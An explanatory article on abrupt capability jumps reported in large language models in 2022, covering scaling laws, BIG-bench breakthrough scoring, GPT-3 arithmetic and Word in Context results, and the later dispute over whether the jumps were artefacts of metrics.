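# Abrupt capability jumps reported in large language models in 2022, and their use in 2023 to question capability forecasts

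## What was predictable about language models in 2022?

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. Developers train one on a very large body of writing, and in the years up to 2022 they made these models steadily larger because larger ones generally worked better. In 2022 several research groups reported exceptions to this gradual improvement. On some tasks every small model failed but a larger one succeeded, and on others larger models did worse than small ones. In 2023, papers on AI governance cited these reports as a reason to distrust forecasts, made before a model is trained, of what it will be able to do. Researchers have since disagreed about how much of the abruptness came from the models and how much from the way their answers were scored.

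The reports surprised people because one property of language models was already predictable, namely their average error in guessing the next piece of text.

### Models, prompts and scores

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given some text, it assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. To write a passage, the program picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation. The probabilities depend on the model's parameters, the adjustable numbers inside it. Developers train the model by showing it real text and slightly adjusting the parameters to make the token that actually came next more probable.

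Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) gives a rule of thumb of about six operations per parameter for each training token. A model with 175 billion parameters trained on 300 billion tokens therefore needs about 3 × 10²³ FLOP.

Loss measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better. For a single token, it is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that followed. The loss is 0.69 if that probability was one half, 2.30 if it was one tenth, and 4.61 if it was one hundredth. Researchers average this over text that they kept out of the training data.

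Researchers can tell little from a model's loss about whether it can translate or do arithmetic, so they test it on tasks. In 2022 they usually did this with few-shot prompting, which *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) made popular with OpenAI's model GPT-3. The experimenter writes solved examples into the input, typically 10 to 100 for GPT-3, then adds an unsolved one for the model to complete. The model's parameters do not change. The examples can greatly affect the score. On WebQuestions, a set of factual questions, GPT-3 scored 14.4% with an instruction and no examples, 25.3% with one example and 41.5% in the few-shot setting.

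A benchmark is a fixed set of such cases with a rule for scoring them. The most common score is accuracy, the share of answers that are right. For multiple-choice questions, Brown and colleagues took the option that the model rated most probable as its answer, in most cases after correcting for the options' length. Random guessing on four-option questions gets about 25% right, which is called the chance level, so a score of 27% is very weak evidence of any ability. When the model has to write out its answer and only an exact match counts, the chance level is close to zero.

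### Scaling laws

A scaling law is a formula that researchers fit to the losses of models they have already trained and then use to estimate the loss of a larger one. Kaplan and colleagues trained models of between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters. They found that loss fell as a power law in the number of parameters, in the amount of training data and in training compute, provided that the other factors did not hold the model back. For parameters the law is

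L(N) = (K / N)^0.076

where L is the loss, N the number of parameters (leaving out those that only encode the vocabulary and the positions of tokens) and K a constant of about 8.8 × 10¹³. In a power law, multiplying N by a given factor always multiplies the loss by the same factor, wherever one starts. Here each doubling of N multiplies the loss by 0.95. For compute the exponent is 0.050, so ten times the compute, well spent, multiplies the loss by about 0.89. Plotted with logarithmic scales on both axes, a power law is a straight line, and extrapolating it is a matter of extending the line.

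In an example with invented numbers, a laboratory trains three small models with 10¹⁸, 10¹⁹ and 10²⁰ FLOP and measures losses of 4.00, 3.60 and 3.24. Each tenfold increase in compute has multiplied the loss by 0.9. The laboratory plans a model with 10²² FLOP, two further tenfold increases, and so expects a loss of 3.24 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 2.62. The typical probability (the geometric mean) that the model assigns to the correct next token should therefore rise from about 4% in the largest trial to about 7%. The laboratory can make this prediction before training the planned model, which will use a hundred times as much compute as the largest trial. But it cannot tell from the predicted loss whether the model will be able to add two three-digit numbers.

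Real extrapolations of this kind held up well. When Brown and colleagues trained GPT-3, they extended the compute trend by two more orders of magnitude and saw only a slight departure from the line, if any. The line cannot go on for ever, though, since it would eventually reach a loss near zero, and text is never fully predictable. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, therefore used a formula with a floor:

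L(N, D) = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

D is the number of training tokens, and A, B, α and β are constants that the researchers fit to the data. E is the loss that even an ideal predictor would have. The other two terms shrink as the model and its training data grow, but enlarging the model without adding data shrinks only the A term.

The two groups disagreed about how to divide a compute budget between parameters and data. For ten times the compute, Kaplan's group had recommended a model 5.5 times larger and 1.8 times as many tokens. Hoffmann and colleagues, who had trained over 400 models, concluded that both should grow equally, by about 3.2 times each. They attributed the difference partly to the earlier group's use of the same training length and learning-rate schedule for every model, and noted that many of the earlier models were very small. DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, had already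 trained Gopher, a model with 280 billion parameters. The new fit implied that the same compute would produce a better model with a quarter of the parameters and four times the data. Hoffmann and colleagues tested this prediction by training such a model, Chinchilla, which beat Gopher across a wide range of tasks. On MMLU, a collection of four-option exam questions in 57 subjects, Chinchilla averaged 67.5%, more than seven points above Gopher.

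So forecasts of loss had their own errors, and an imperfect recipe had led developers to train models too large for their data. The constants are still debated. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024) partly reconstructed the data behind the 2022 fit and disputed its confidence intervals. The broad pattern has held up better. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still describes returns of a similar size, with loss falling by a few percent for each doubling of model size or data.

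### The models behind the 2022 reports

Much of the evidence from 2022 comes from five model families. A family is a set of models of different sizes that one developer built to much the same design. Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, the survey that gave the sudden jumps their usual name, list the sizes and training compute of each. The largest members are these:

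| Family | Developer | Parameters | Training tokens | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | OpenAI | 175 billion | 300 billion | 3.14 × 10²³ |
| LaMDA | Google | 137 billion | 674 billion | 5.54 × 10²³ |
| Gopher | DeepMind | 280 billion | 325 billion | 5.46 × 10²³ |
| Chinchilla | DeepMind | 70 billion | 1.34 trillion | 5.63 × 10²³ |
| PaLM | Google | 540 billion | 780 billion | 2.53 × 10²⁴ |

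The compute figures agree with the rule of six operations per parameter per token. However, *LaMDA* (2022) gives a conflicting figure for its model of 3.55 × 10²³ FLOP, calculated from the number of chips, their speed and utilisation, and the 57.7 days that training took. The gap is small compared with the differences that matter in the later comparisons, which are factors of ten or more, but it shows that a point on these graphs may be somewhat to the left or right of its true position.

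Parameter count alone is a poor measure of scale. Chinchilla, the smallest model in the table, had slightly more training compute than Gopher. For this reason, Wei and colleagues mostly plot performance against compute, but they warn that no single quantity captures scale.

Large gaps between model sizes can also hide gradual improvement. The survey lists thirteen sizes of LaMDA and eight of GPT-3, but only four of Gopher and three of PaLM. The next size of Gopher after 7.1 billion parameters is 280 billion, which used more than 40 times as much compute. If the smaller model fails at a task and the larger one succeeds, those two results can't show whether the ability appeared all at once or developed gradually between the two sizes.

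### From compute to loss, and from loss to a score

A training run of this size cost millions of dollars, and developers could usually afford only one. They therefore had good reason to want a forecast before training, as did anyone worried about what the finished model might do. To make one, a forecaster first uses scaling laws to estimate the model's loss from the planned compute, then estimates from that loss how the model will score on a particular task. The dispute that began in 2022 is about the second step.

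Brown and colleagues averaged the results of GPT-3 and seven smaller versions across 42 benchmarks and found that the average rose steadily with model size, though they cautioned against treating it as a rigorous measure. They also found fairly smooth improvement on most individual tasks. For example, accuracy on TriviaQA, a test of general knowledge, rose evenly with model size.

Individual tasks can depart from this for several reasons. Accuracy measures only whether the model ranks the right option first, and a model can give that option more and more probability while still ranking a wrong one above it. Wei and colleagues found something like this on six tasks from BIG-bench, a benchmark of more than 200 tasks. The loss on the answers improved at model sizes where the scores stayed near chance. The prompt can also affect accuracy. On LAMBADA, where the model has to supply the last word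 of a passage, putting examples in the prompt lowered the accuracy of the smallest GPT-3 model by almost 20% and raised that of the largest by 10%. A forecaster who knew only the two models' losses on general text could not have predicted this.

### Predictable loss, unpredictable abilities

The best-known statement of the problem is *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models*, which Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues published in February 2022, some months before the survey of emergent abilities. They wrote it at the AI company Anthropic, and several of them, including Jared Kaplan, had worked on the original scaling laws. They argued that large models combine a highly predictable loss with specific abilities that nobody can predict ahead of time, and supported this with jumps in arithmetic, exam questions and program writing.

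Ganguli and colleagues argue that an ability can appear suddenly while the loss falls smoothly because any one task is "a tiny slice of a model's output probability distribution". The loss is an average over all the test text, so a large change in a small part of the text may barely affect it. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that one token in a million is the answer to an addition problem. If the loss on those tokens dropped from 5 to almost 0, the probability the model gave the right answer would rise from below 1% to nearly 100%. The average loss would fall by only about 0.000005, too little to notice on a scaling curve. Ganguli and colleagues compare this to the weather, where a single day is harder to predict than a season's average.

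This argument shows that one ability can jump while the loss curve stays smooth. It gives no reason to expect a jump, because the ability could just as well improve gradually, and the paper acknowledges that it is unclear when or why abrupt changes happen. The comparison with weather is also loose. Daily weather scatters around the seasonal average, whereas a rise in a model's addition score might recur every time someone trained the same series of models. In that case, the rise would be hard to predict from the loss but might still be predictable from something else, such as a finer measure of progress on addition. Wei and colleagues are more careful, defining emergent abilities as ones that nobody could predict simply by extrapolating the performance of smaller models. Their definition allows for prediction by other methods, and later researchers tried several.

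Ganguli and colleagues also described a kind of surprise that persists after training. People can type anything into a language model, so an ability may go unnoticed until somebody asks for it. To illustrate this, they gave models descriptions of criminal defendants and asked which would reoffend, a use they consider illegitimate. The largest model, with 52 billion parameters, was right 63% of the time, compared with 66% for COMPAS, a commercial risk-scoring tool. When the description included the defendant's race, the model wrongly predicted reoffending for Black defendants 2.21 times as often as for white defendants, compared with 1.92 times for COMPAS. A developer who never thought to test for this would not have discovered it through better extrapolation from small models.

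"Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models" concluded that larger models might have harmful abilities that smaller ones lack, and that developers would struggle to anticipate them. However, its three examples of abrupt change are all harmless skills. The harmful property it tracked most directly across model sizes, the toxicity of generated text, rose smoothly.

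## Which BIG-bench tasks showed sudden jumps?

Ganguli and colleagues had offered three examples of abrupt change. In 2022, the Beyond the Imitation Game benchmark, or BIG-bench, let researchers examine how common such changes were by providing many tasks and the same models' results on all of them. According to Quanta Magazine's *How Quickly Do Large Language Models Learn Unexpected Skills?*, 450 researchers compiled its 204 tasks, and on some of them scores stayed near zero as models grew and then jumped. The researchers called this "breakthrough" behaviour.

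### Scoring one task across many model sizes

BIG-bench tasks range from arithmetic and reading comprehension to logic puzzles, proverbs and chess. Each task is scored with one or more metrics. The two most relevant here, multiple-choice grade and exact string match, give no credit for a near miss. Multiple-choice grade is accuracy on multiple-choice questions, and exact string match requires the written answer to be identical to the target.

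To draw a scaling curve for a task, researchers ask every model in a family the same questions, average each model's scores, and plot the averages against parameter count or training compute. They can repeat this with different numbers of solved examples in the prompt. For *How Predictable Are Large Language Model Capabilities?*, Ye, Fu and colleagues (2023) collected 56,143 such results from BIG-bench's public records. Each result lists the model family, the number of parameters, the task, the number of solved examples (zero to five) and a score rescaled to between 0 and 1. The total excludes tasks with fewer than 100 questions and tasks on which every model scored zero.

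The records contain many results but cover only 51 models in six families, and three of those families are variants of a single series called BIG-G. A typical curve therefore has eight or nine points, and some have far fewer.

### A formula for abruptness

BIG-bench included formulas for describing the shape of these curves. Ye and colleagues mention two of them. "Linearity" measures how reliably scores improve with scale, and "breakthroughness" measures how far a model learns a task only after passing some critical size. The breakthroughness formula appears, under the name "emergence score", in Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, a 2023 paper that disputes the jumps:

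B = ± (highest score − lowest score) / √(median of (yᵢ − yᵢ₋₁)²)

The values y₁, y₂ and so on are the scores in order of model size. The sign is positive if the model with the highest score is larger than the model with the lowest, and negative otherwise. The denominator is the square root of the median squared step between neighbouring models, which gives the size of a typical step. B is large when the whole rise is much bigger than a typical step.

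Four invented series of six models show how the formula behaves:

| Scores, smallest model to largest | Range | Typical step | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0.01, 0.01, 0.02, 0.08, 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.01 | 80 |
| 0, 0.16, 0.32, 0.48, 0.64, 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.16 | 5 |
| 0.25, 0.26, 0.25, 0.26, 0.25, 0.35 | 0.10 | 0.01 | 10 |
| 0.25, 0.26, 0.25, 0.26, 0.35, 0.26 | 0.10 | 0.01 | 10 |

In the top row, the steps are 0.01, 0, 0.01, 0.06 and 0.72. Their squares, from smallest to largest, are 0, 0.0001, 0.0001, 0.0036 and 0.5184. The median is 0.0001 and its square root is 0.01, so B is 0.80 / 0.01, or 80. The second row covers the same range in six evenly spaced scores, so B is only 5.

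The formula is sensitive to jumps because it uses the median step, which one large step leaves unchanged. For the same reason, a single odd result can produce a high value. The models in the third row score near chance for a four-option test until the largest one reaches 0.35. They gain an eighth as much as the steadily improving models, yet B is twice as high. In the bottom row, the second-largest model scores 0.35 and the largest falls back to chance, but B is still 10.

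Scores like that 0.35 can come from luck when a task has few questions. The logical arguments task, which Wei and colleagues count as emergent, has only 32. Random guesses on 32 four-option questions would get eight right on average, with a standard deviation of about 2.4, so eleven correct answers (0.34) would not be remarkable. Schaeffer and colleagues add that a search of BIG-bench offers many chances to find such a result. They count at least 220 tasks, about 40 metrics and about ten model families. That makes roughly 88,000 combinations (they print about a million), and some of these will show a jump by accident.

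B also depends on the number of models. For evenly spaced scores it is one less than that number, so an even rise gives 12 for a family of thirteen and 2 for a family of three. The formula breaks down with only three models, the number in the PaLM family. If the median of two numbers is taken as their average, scores of 0, 0 and 0.80 give a B of about 1.4, which is lower than the 2 for an even rise. If most models in a family score exactly zero, as can happen under exact string match, the typical step is zero and B is undefined. Schaeffer and colleagues accept that a high B "only suggests emergence", and they also used a set of labels assigned by hand.

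### Sorting 210 tasks by hand

Those labels came from Wei and colleagues, who went through 210 BIG-bench tasks and sorted them by the shape of their curves. They called a task emergent if scores were near random up to some scale and then rose substantially above random, as opposed to climbing smoothly. Adding up the lists in their appendix gives these totals:

| Label | Tasks | Share | Examples |
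|---|---|---|---|
| Rose smoothly | 58 | 28% | general knowledge, unit conversion |
| Emergent with GPT-3 or LaMDA | 25 | 12% | sports understanding, word sorting |
| Emergent with PaLM | 42 | 20% | English proverbs, geometric shapes |
| At chance for every model | 45 | 21% | sudoku, checkmate in one move |
| None of these | 40 | 19% | spelling bee, high-low game |

Sixty-seven tasks, about a third, counted as emergent. Of the remaining 40, models beat chance on 27, but their scores had no relation to scale, and on five they got worse as they grew. Three tasks had too few questions and three had incomplete results. The last two fit no category. One of these was the task named "arithmetic", on which scores jumped at one billion parameters. The labellers noted the jump but had no category for jumps in models that small.

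Performance improved smoothly on 58 of the 210 BIG-bench tasks, according to the hand labels. Among the 125 tasks that clearly improved with scale, sudden rises slightly outnumbered smooth ones. These totals don't match the usual description of BIG-bench, such as Quanta Magazine's report that performance improved smoothly on most tasks.

Wei and colleagues call their definition of emergence "potentially subjective" because someone has to decide what counts as near-random, and any numerical rule would contain the same judgement. Two of them labelled the tasks together, agreed with confidence on every task they called emergent, and published the full list so that others could check it. Because they worked together, we don't know how often two people labelling separately would agree. Researchers have classified at least one task differently. Schaeffer and colleagues reproduce BIG-bench's curve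 for the "periodic elements" task as an example of a published emergent ability, while Wei and colleagues list the task as rising smoothly.

Some of the 210 tasks also test overlapping skills. The smooth group includes five versions of simple arithmetic that differ mainly in format. Two versions of BBQ, a test of social bias, have different labels, one for improving smoothly and the other for getting worse with scale.

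The count of emergent tasks also depended on which models existed. Wei and colleagues listed a task under PaLM only if every earlier model had scored near random on it. Without PaLM, the same procedure would have found 25 emergent tasks and 87 on which no model beat chance. They concluded that the 45 tasks still at chance with PaLM included were candidates for later jumps.

Wei, in *137 emergent abilities of large language models*, breaks down the same 67 tasks by the first model to beat chance:

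| First model above chance | Training compute (FLOP) | Tasks |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, 13 billion parameters | 2.31 × 10²² | 2 |
| GPT-3, 175 billion | 3.14 × 10²³ | 15 |
| LaMDA, 137 billion | 5.54 × 10²³ | 8 |
| PaLM, 8 billion | 3.74 × 10²² | 3 |
| PaLM, 62 billion | 2.90 × 10²³ | 14 |
| PaLM, 540 billion | 2.53 × 10²⁴ | 25 |

On 48 of the 67 tasks, the rise came at the largest model in its family. The evidence for a jump within that family is therefore a single high point at the end of the curve, with no larger model to show whether scores kept rising. The compute gap before that point is also wide, almost 14-fold for GPT-3 and nearly ninefold for PaLM, so it could hide a gradual rise, as with Gopher. This does not mean the results were flukes, since many tasks had plenty of questions and some of the rises were very large.

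### Four tasks in detail

Wei and colleagues chose four BIG-bench tasks to illustrate the pattern. All four used two solved examples in the prompt.

The modified arithmetic task covers addition and subtraction of three-digit numbers and multiplication of two-digit numbers. GPT-3 and LaMDA scored close to zero over several orders of magnitude of compute. GPT-3's score then rose sharply at 13 billion parameters and about 2 × 10²² FLOP, and LaMDA's at 68 billion parameters and about 10²³ FLOP.

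In the phonetic transliteration task, a model converts text to or from the International Phonetic Alphabet, which dictionaries use to show pronunciation. The metric is BLEU, which compares runs of words in the output with those in a reference answer, giving some partial credit. In Wei's breakdown, the first model to do clearly better than chance is the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, trained with 3.14 × 10²³ FLOP.

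In word unscrambling, a model must write the word that a set of jumbled letters forms, and only an exact match counts. Wei lists the largest LaMDA model, trained with 5.54 × 10²³ FLOP, as the first to show this ability.

The last of the four, Persian question answering, is multiple choice. Neither GPT-3 nor LaMDA beat chance at any size. PaLM did at 62 billion parameters, trained with 2.90 × 10²³ FLOP.

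In Wei's own breakdown, the compute at which the four abilities first appeared varies by a factor of 24, so the survey's main text is loose in placing the last three rises "at around the same model scale" as those in arithmetic. For Persian, the survey says elsewhere that a model needed both PaLM's training data and 62 billion parameters. Nearly all the hand-labelled jumps, including those in arithmetic and unscrambling, occurred under metrics that gave no partial credit, and Schaeffer and colleagues later argued that the metrics had created the jumps.

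The arithmetic results also show that models trained with similar amounts of compute can differ in ability. The survey lists a 29-billion-parameter LaMDA model trained with 2.30 × 10²² FLOP, almost the same compute as the 13-billion-parameter GPT-3 model. The GPT-3 model could do some of the arithmetic, while the LaMDA model still scored near zero. The GPT-3 model was trained on 300 billion tokens and the LaMDA model on 132 billion, which may partly explain the difference.

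But the jump did occur in both families, which made it predictable in a limited sense. Ye and colleagues trained a small neural network on most of the BIG-bench records and used it to predict the rest. They measured its accuracy by R², the share of the variation in scores that the predictions account for, where 1 is perfect. Modified arithmetic was among the most predictable tasks in the benchmark, despite its high breakthroughness. They attribute this to the training records, which included the same jump in other models or with a different number of solved examples, so the network could infer where it would come. Across all the tasks that Wei and colleagues called emergent, R² was 0.94, compared with 0.95 for the others.

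This experiment tests filling gaps, which is much easier than forecasting. The network usually had results for the same task from similar models, and sometimes from the same model with one more or one fewer example in the prompt. When Ye and colleagues withheld all the results of certain model families on certain tasks, overall R² fell to 0.86. In another of their harder tests, the network predicted several jumps that never happened. They also found larger models harder to predict than smaller ones. Still, the experiment separates a surge in performance from its unpredictability, which some accounts of emergence treat as the same thing. *Characterizing Emergent Phenomena in Large Language Models* (Wei and Tay, 2022) calls a task emergent when performance "unpredictably surges" at a certain scale. Whoever assigned the hand labels looked only at the shape of completed curves, and did not test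 whether anyone could have predicted the surge.

### Were some kinds of task more prone to jumps?

Wei and colleagues used the keywords that contributors had attached to their tasks to check whether jumps were concentrated in certain kinds of task. A forecaster who knew that jumps happened mainly in multi-step reasoning, for example, could at least be wary of predictions about reasoning. For each keyword with at least five tasks, the researchers compared the percentage of tasks that were emergent, since a raw count would mostly show which keywords were common.

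The five keywords with the highest percentages of emergent tasks were analogical reasoning, word sense disambiguation (working out which meaning of a word is intended), truthfulness, social reasoning and emotional understanding. Logical and causal reasoning did not stand out. Arithmetic and mathematics had relatively few emergent tasks, which surprised the researchers because some of the earliest examples of emergence were in arithmetic. They concluded that there was no clear trend.

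The comparison could have missed a moderate trend because most keywords had fewer than twenty tasks. Under a keyword with only five, changing one task's label moves the percentage by twenty points. A task could also have several keywords. The failures were easier to explain. On eight of the thirteen visual reasoning tasks, no model beat chance, as might be expected of models trained on text. Tasks that involved computer code, long inputs or several steps also had a large share of flat curves.

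### When the model with less compute did better

The 14 tasks in Wei's breakdown that first rose with the 62-billion-parameter PaLM are the clearest evidence in BIG-bench about compute. They include Persian question answering, logic grid puzzles, two tests of understanding metaphors, reading comprehension from the GRE (an exam for admission to American graduate schools) and guessing the title of a film from emoji. On all of them the largest GPT-3 and the largest LaMDA scored near chance, although both were bigger models with more training compute:

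| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Training compute (FLOP) | Result on the 14 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM | 62 billion | 780 billion | 2.90 × 10²³ | above chance |
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 300 billion | 3.14 × 10²³ | near chance |
| LaMDA | 137 billion | 674 billion | 5.54 × 10²³ | near chance |

GPT-3 used only 8% more compute than this PaLM model, which is within the uncertainty of these estimates. The comparison with LaMDA is more reliable, because LaMDA used over a fifth more compute than the PaLM model even on Google's own lower estimate of 3.55 × 10²³ FLOP.

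Nobody has established why PaLM did better. Wei and colleagues suggest that it may have benefited from training data with more code and more languages than LaMDA's, and from differences in design, such as splitting numbers into digits. They say that training new versions of the model to test each difference separately would have cost too much. More multilingual text could plausibly explain the Persian result, but splitting numbers into digits can hardly have helped with metaphors. The amount of text may also have mattered, since PaLM was trained on 2.6 times as many tokens as GPT-3, though only about a sixth more than LaMDA.

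Whatever the cause, these results rule out forecasts that assume each ability appears once training compute passes a certain threshold, the same for every developer. On each of these 14 tasks, the PaLM model succeeded with less training compute than GPT-3 and LaMDA, which both failed, so no single threshold fits all three models. A forecaster who made this assumption and had seen only GPT-3 and LaMDA would have underestimated PaLM, expecting a model with less compute than either to fail.

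Wei and colleagues write that the scale at which an ability appears can change, and that better data or training methods might let smaller models acquire it. They cite a case in which a short extra stage of training, with a different objective, enabled a model to beat chance on several BIG-bench tasks. The extra stage used 0.1% more compute, according to the title of the paper that reported it.

Compute is a better guide within one family, where the developer keeps the data and design much the same from one size to the next. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) supports this with evidence from later models. The researchers gathered 77 models from 21 families and tried to predict the stronger models' scores from the weaker ones' on word unscrambling, Persian question answering, three-digit subtraction and two-digit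 multiplication. With so many models plotted, the sudden rises became steep but smooth S-shaped curves. Predictions from training compute alone were much worse than predictions from a summary of each model's results on standard benchmarks, which the researchers say is probably because compute is not comparable between families. Within a single family, the main component of that summary rose steadily with the logarithm of compute. However, a model has to exist before it can be tested on the benchmarks, so anyone forecasting a planned model's performance would have to estimate its benchmark results too.

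Ruan and colleagues' data also show that the thresholds had fallen in two years. They had planned to treat every model trained with up to 8.4 × 10²² FLOP as weak and predict the performance of the rest. For the two arithmetic tasks, they had to lower the limit to a quarter of that because too many of the weak models already had near-perfect scores. In the 2022 results, LaMDA had needed about 10²³ FLOP to score clearly above zero on modified arithmetic.

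## Which other tasks and prompting methods seemed to appear suddenly?

Some of the best-known jumps came from outside BIG-bench. Ganguli and colleagues took their three examples from tests that developers had run on their own models. Wei and colleagues added more tasks and listed prompting and training methods that helped large models but not small ones.

### Addition in GPT-3

Brown and colleagues gave each of the eight GPT-3 models 2,000 random problems of every type, such as "What is 98 plus 45?". The prompt contained 50 solved examples, and only an exact answer counted. The percentages of correct answers for five of the models were:

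| Parameters | Two-digit addition | Three-digit | Four-digit | Five-digit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 125 million | 2.0 | 0.15 | 0 | 0 |
| 2.7 billion | 8.9 | 0.75 | 0.15 | 0 |
| 6.7 billion | 11.9 | 0.90 | 0.15 | 0 |
| 13 billion | 55.5 | 8.4 | 0.40 | 0.05 |
| 175 billion | 100 | 80.4 | 25.5 | 9.3 |

Ganguli and colleagues used the three-digit column. Every model with fewer than 6 billion parameters scored below 1%, the 13-billion-parameter model scored 8% and the largest scored 80%. With 2,000 problems per test, luck cannot explain differences of this size. But Ganguli and colleagues exaggerate when they write that the ability appeared after "several orders of magnitude of nothing". The largest model that scored below 1% was about 54 times the size of the smallest, which is less than two orders of magnitude. Within that range, correct answers rose from 3 to 18 out of 2,000.

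The model size at which the jump occurs depends on the length of the numbers. On two-digit addition, most of the first rise came between 6.7 and 13 billion parameters, less than a doubling in size. On five-digit addition, only the largest model had begun to succeed. Wei and colleagues describe three-digit arithmetic as first appearing in the 13-billion-parameter model, which still got more than 90% of the additions wrong.

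Scores also depended on the prompt. On three-digit addition, the 13-billion-parameter model scored 8% with 50 solved examples, 15.4% with one and 1.4% with none. The largest model scored 65.5% with one example and 34.2% with none. The increase between the two models is large with all three prompts, but the 8% figure applies only to the 50-example prompt.

Memorisation is unlikely to explain the arithmetic results. Brown and colleagues searched the training data for their three-digit problems and found 17 of the 2,000 additions and 2 of the 2,000 subtractions. The largest model's errors included failing to carry a one, which suggests that it was attempting the calculation.

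The same eight models showed no such jump on other tests with exact answers. In one artificial task, they had to restore a word whose letters had been rotated, so that "lyinevitab" became "inevitably". Brown and colleagues report scores of 4.6, 9.3, 10.7, 14.5, 16.7, 21.9, 27.7 and 37.9% from the smallest model to the largest.

### Exam questions and computer programs

The second example comes from the Gopher family's scores on MMLU, the collection of exam questions. Ganguli and colleagues report that every Gopher model below 6 billion parameters scored under 30%, where random guessing would score 25%, and that the 280-billion-parameter model scored 60%. GPT-3 showed a similar but smaller rise. Gopher's two largest models are so far apart in size that these scores cannot show how abrupt the change was.

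Wei and colleagues' survey of emergent abilities describes the same pattern more starkly. It reports that models with about 10 billion parameters or fewer did no better than guessing on average, whereas Ganguli and colleagues call the small models' scores a little better than chance. Wei and colleagues suggest that answering knowledge questions across many subjects might require a model above a certain size, unless it can look up information in an external store, because a model needs enough parameters to hold the facts. This would explain why small models fail, but if the number of stored facts grows gradually, the score could equally rise gradually.

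For program writing, Ganguli and colleagues gave a series of Google models a programming problem and measured the share of each model's programs that solved it. That share rose from 6% to 13% between 68 and 138 billion parameters, after very small gains over the previous hundredfold increase in model size. At seven percentage points, this is the smallest of the three rises. However, the two models differ in size by only a factor of two, which leaves much less room for a gradual rise between them than with Gopher.

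### Truthfulness and directions on a grid

TruthfulQA tests whether a model answers questions truthfully. According to Wei and colleagues, no GPT-3 model beat chance on it, and neither did the small Gopher models, but the 280-billion-parameter Gopher scored more than 20% above chance. The test was built from questions that GPT-3 models tended to get wrong, so GPT-3 is a poor baseline. That selection cannot explain the difference between the small and large Gopher models, though the size gap between them is the same one that affects the MMLU result.

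Another example concerns grounding, the ability to connect a word to what it refers to in the world. In *Mapping Language Models to Grounded Conceptual Spaces*, Patel and Pavlick (2022) asked whether models trained only on text could learn such connections from a few examples. In one of their tasks, the world was a grid written out as text. *Evaluating Spatial Understanding of Large Language Models* (2023), a paper on similar tasks, describes prompts that showed GPT-3 some compass directions, such as north, east and northeast, followed by tests on others, such as south, west and southwest. To pass, a model had to work out how the unseen directions related to the ones in the prompt.

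Patel and Pavlick studied whether the relations between concepts that a model learns from text match those in the world. They found that a model could apply what it had learned to several concepts that were not in the prompt. In the survey's version of the results, only the largest GPT-3 model beat chance, so the jump again depends on the last point of the curve.

### A mistaken diagnosis: Word in Context

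In the Word in Context test, a model reads two sentences that contain the same word and decides whether the word has the same meaning in both. For example, "bank" would have different meanings in a sentence about a river and one about a loan. Random guessing gets 50% right.

GPT-3 failed this test at every size. With one solved example, all eight models scored between 48.6% and 50.3%. With 32 examples, their scores on the development set (questions whose answers researchers can see) ranged from 49.8% to 55.3% with no clear trend. The second-smallest model scored 55.0%, almost as much as the largest. On the official test set, whose answers are hidden, the largest model scored 49.4%. Brown and colleagues list a score of exactly zero for every model when given no examples. Guessing would not produce zeros on a two-option test, so the prompt or the scoring probably caused them.

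Brown and colleagues tried several other phrasings, but none worked well. BERT-Large, a much smaller model further trained on this task, scored 69.6%. The researchers noticed that GPT-3 was also weak on other tasks that involve comparing two pieces of text, such as deciding whether one sentence implies another.

Brown and colleagues offered a possible explanation. GPT-3 processes text from left to right and learns by predicting the next token. A bidirectional model such as BERT can use the text on both sides of a word. Developers often train these models with a denoising objective, in which the model restores missing parts of a passage. Brown and colleagues reasoned that a bidirectional model might help with tasks that require looking back and comparing two passages, and they proposed building one as large as GPT-3.

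The explanation was reasonable, but the comparison with BERT-Large could not test it, because BERT-Large differed from GPT-3 in its training on the task as well as in its design. Results on ANLI, a test of whether one sentence implies another, also suggested that size might matter. All the smaller GPT-3 models scored near the chance level of about 33%, but in one of the test's three rounds the largest model reached 40.2%, compared with 34.5% for the next largest. The difference was unlikely to be luck, since the researchers put the standard deviation at 1.2 points with 1,500 questions.

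Larger left-to-right models later beat chance on Word in Context as well. *Using DeepSpeed and Megatron to Train Megatron-Turing NLG 530B* (2022) reports that a 530-billion-parameter model from Microsoft and Nvidia scored 48.6% with no examples, 51.3% with one and 58.5% with several. GPT-3's best score on the development set was only about three points below that last figure, and it did not hold up on the hidden test. The result for PaLM was clearer. Wei and colleagues report that its score rose significantly between the 62-billion-parameter model and the 540-billion-parameter one. The larger model had about eight times as much training compute as GPT-3 and none of the major design changes that Brown and colleagues had suggested.

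The comparison within the PaLM family is better evidence about scale than one between PaLM and GPT-3, which also had different training data. The PaLM result shows that a bidirectional design was unnecessary, but it does not test whether such a design could have allowed a smaller model to succeed, which is closer to what Brown and colleagues had proposed.

GPT-3's scores stayed flat across a 1,400-fold range of model sizes, which looked like evidence of a built-in limit. Anyone extending that curve would have expected the next model to fail too. No one could tell from the scores whether left-to-right models could never do the task or just needed to be larger.

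### Methods that helped only large models

The survey by Wei and colleagues also counts some prompting and training methods as emergent because they make no difference, or do harm, until the model is large enough. The relevant measure is the gain over not using the method, so a method can be emergent even if models already do the task moderately well without it.

In chain-of-thought prompting, the solved examples in the prompt include the reasoning that leads to each answer. If a library has 40 books, lends 15 and buys 8, an ordinary example would give only the answer, 33, while a chain-of-thought example would first show that 40 − 15 = 25 and then that 25 + 8 = 33. The model then tends to write out its own intermediate steps before answering a new question. On mathematical word problems, this beat ordinary prompting only once LaMDA reached 68 billion parameters, probably because a model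 gains little from writing out steps if it makes mistakes in them.

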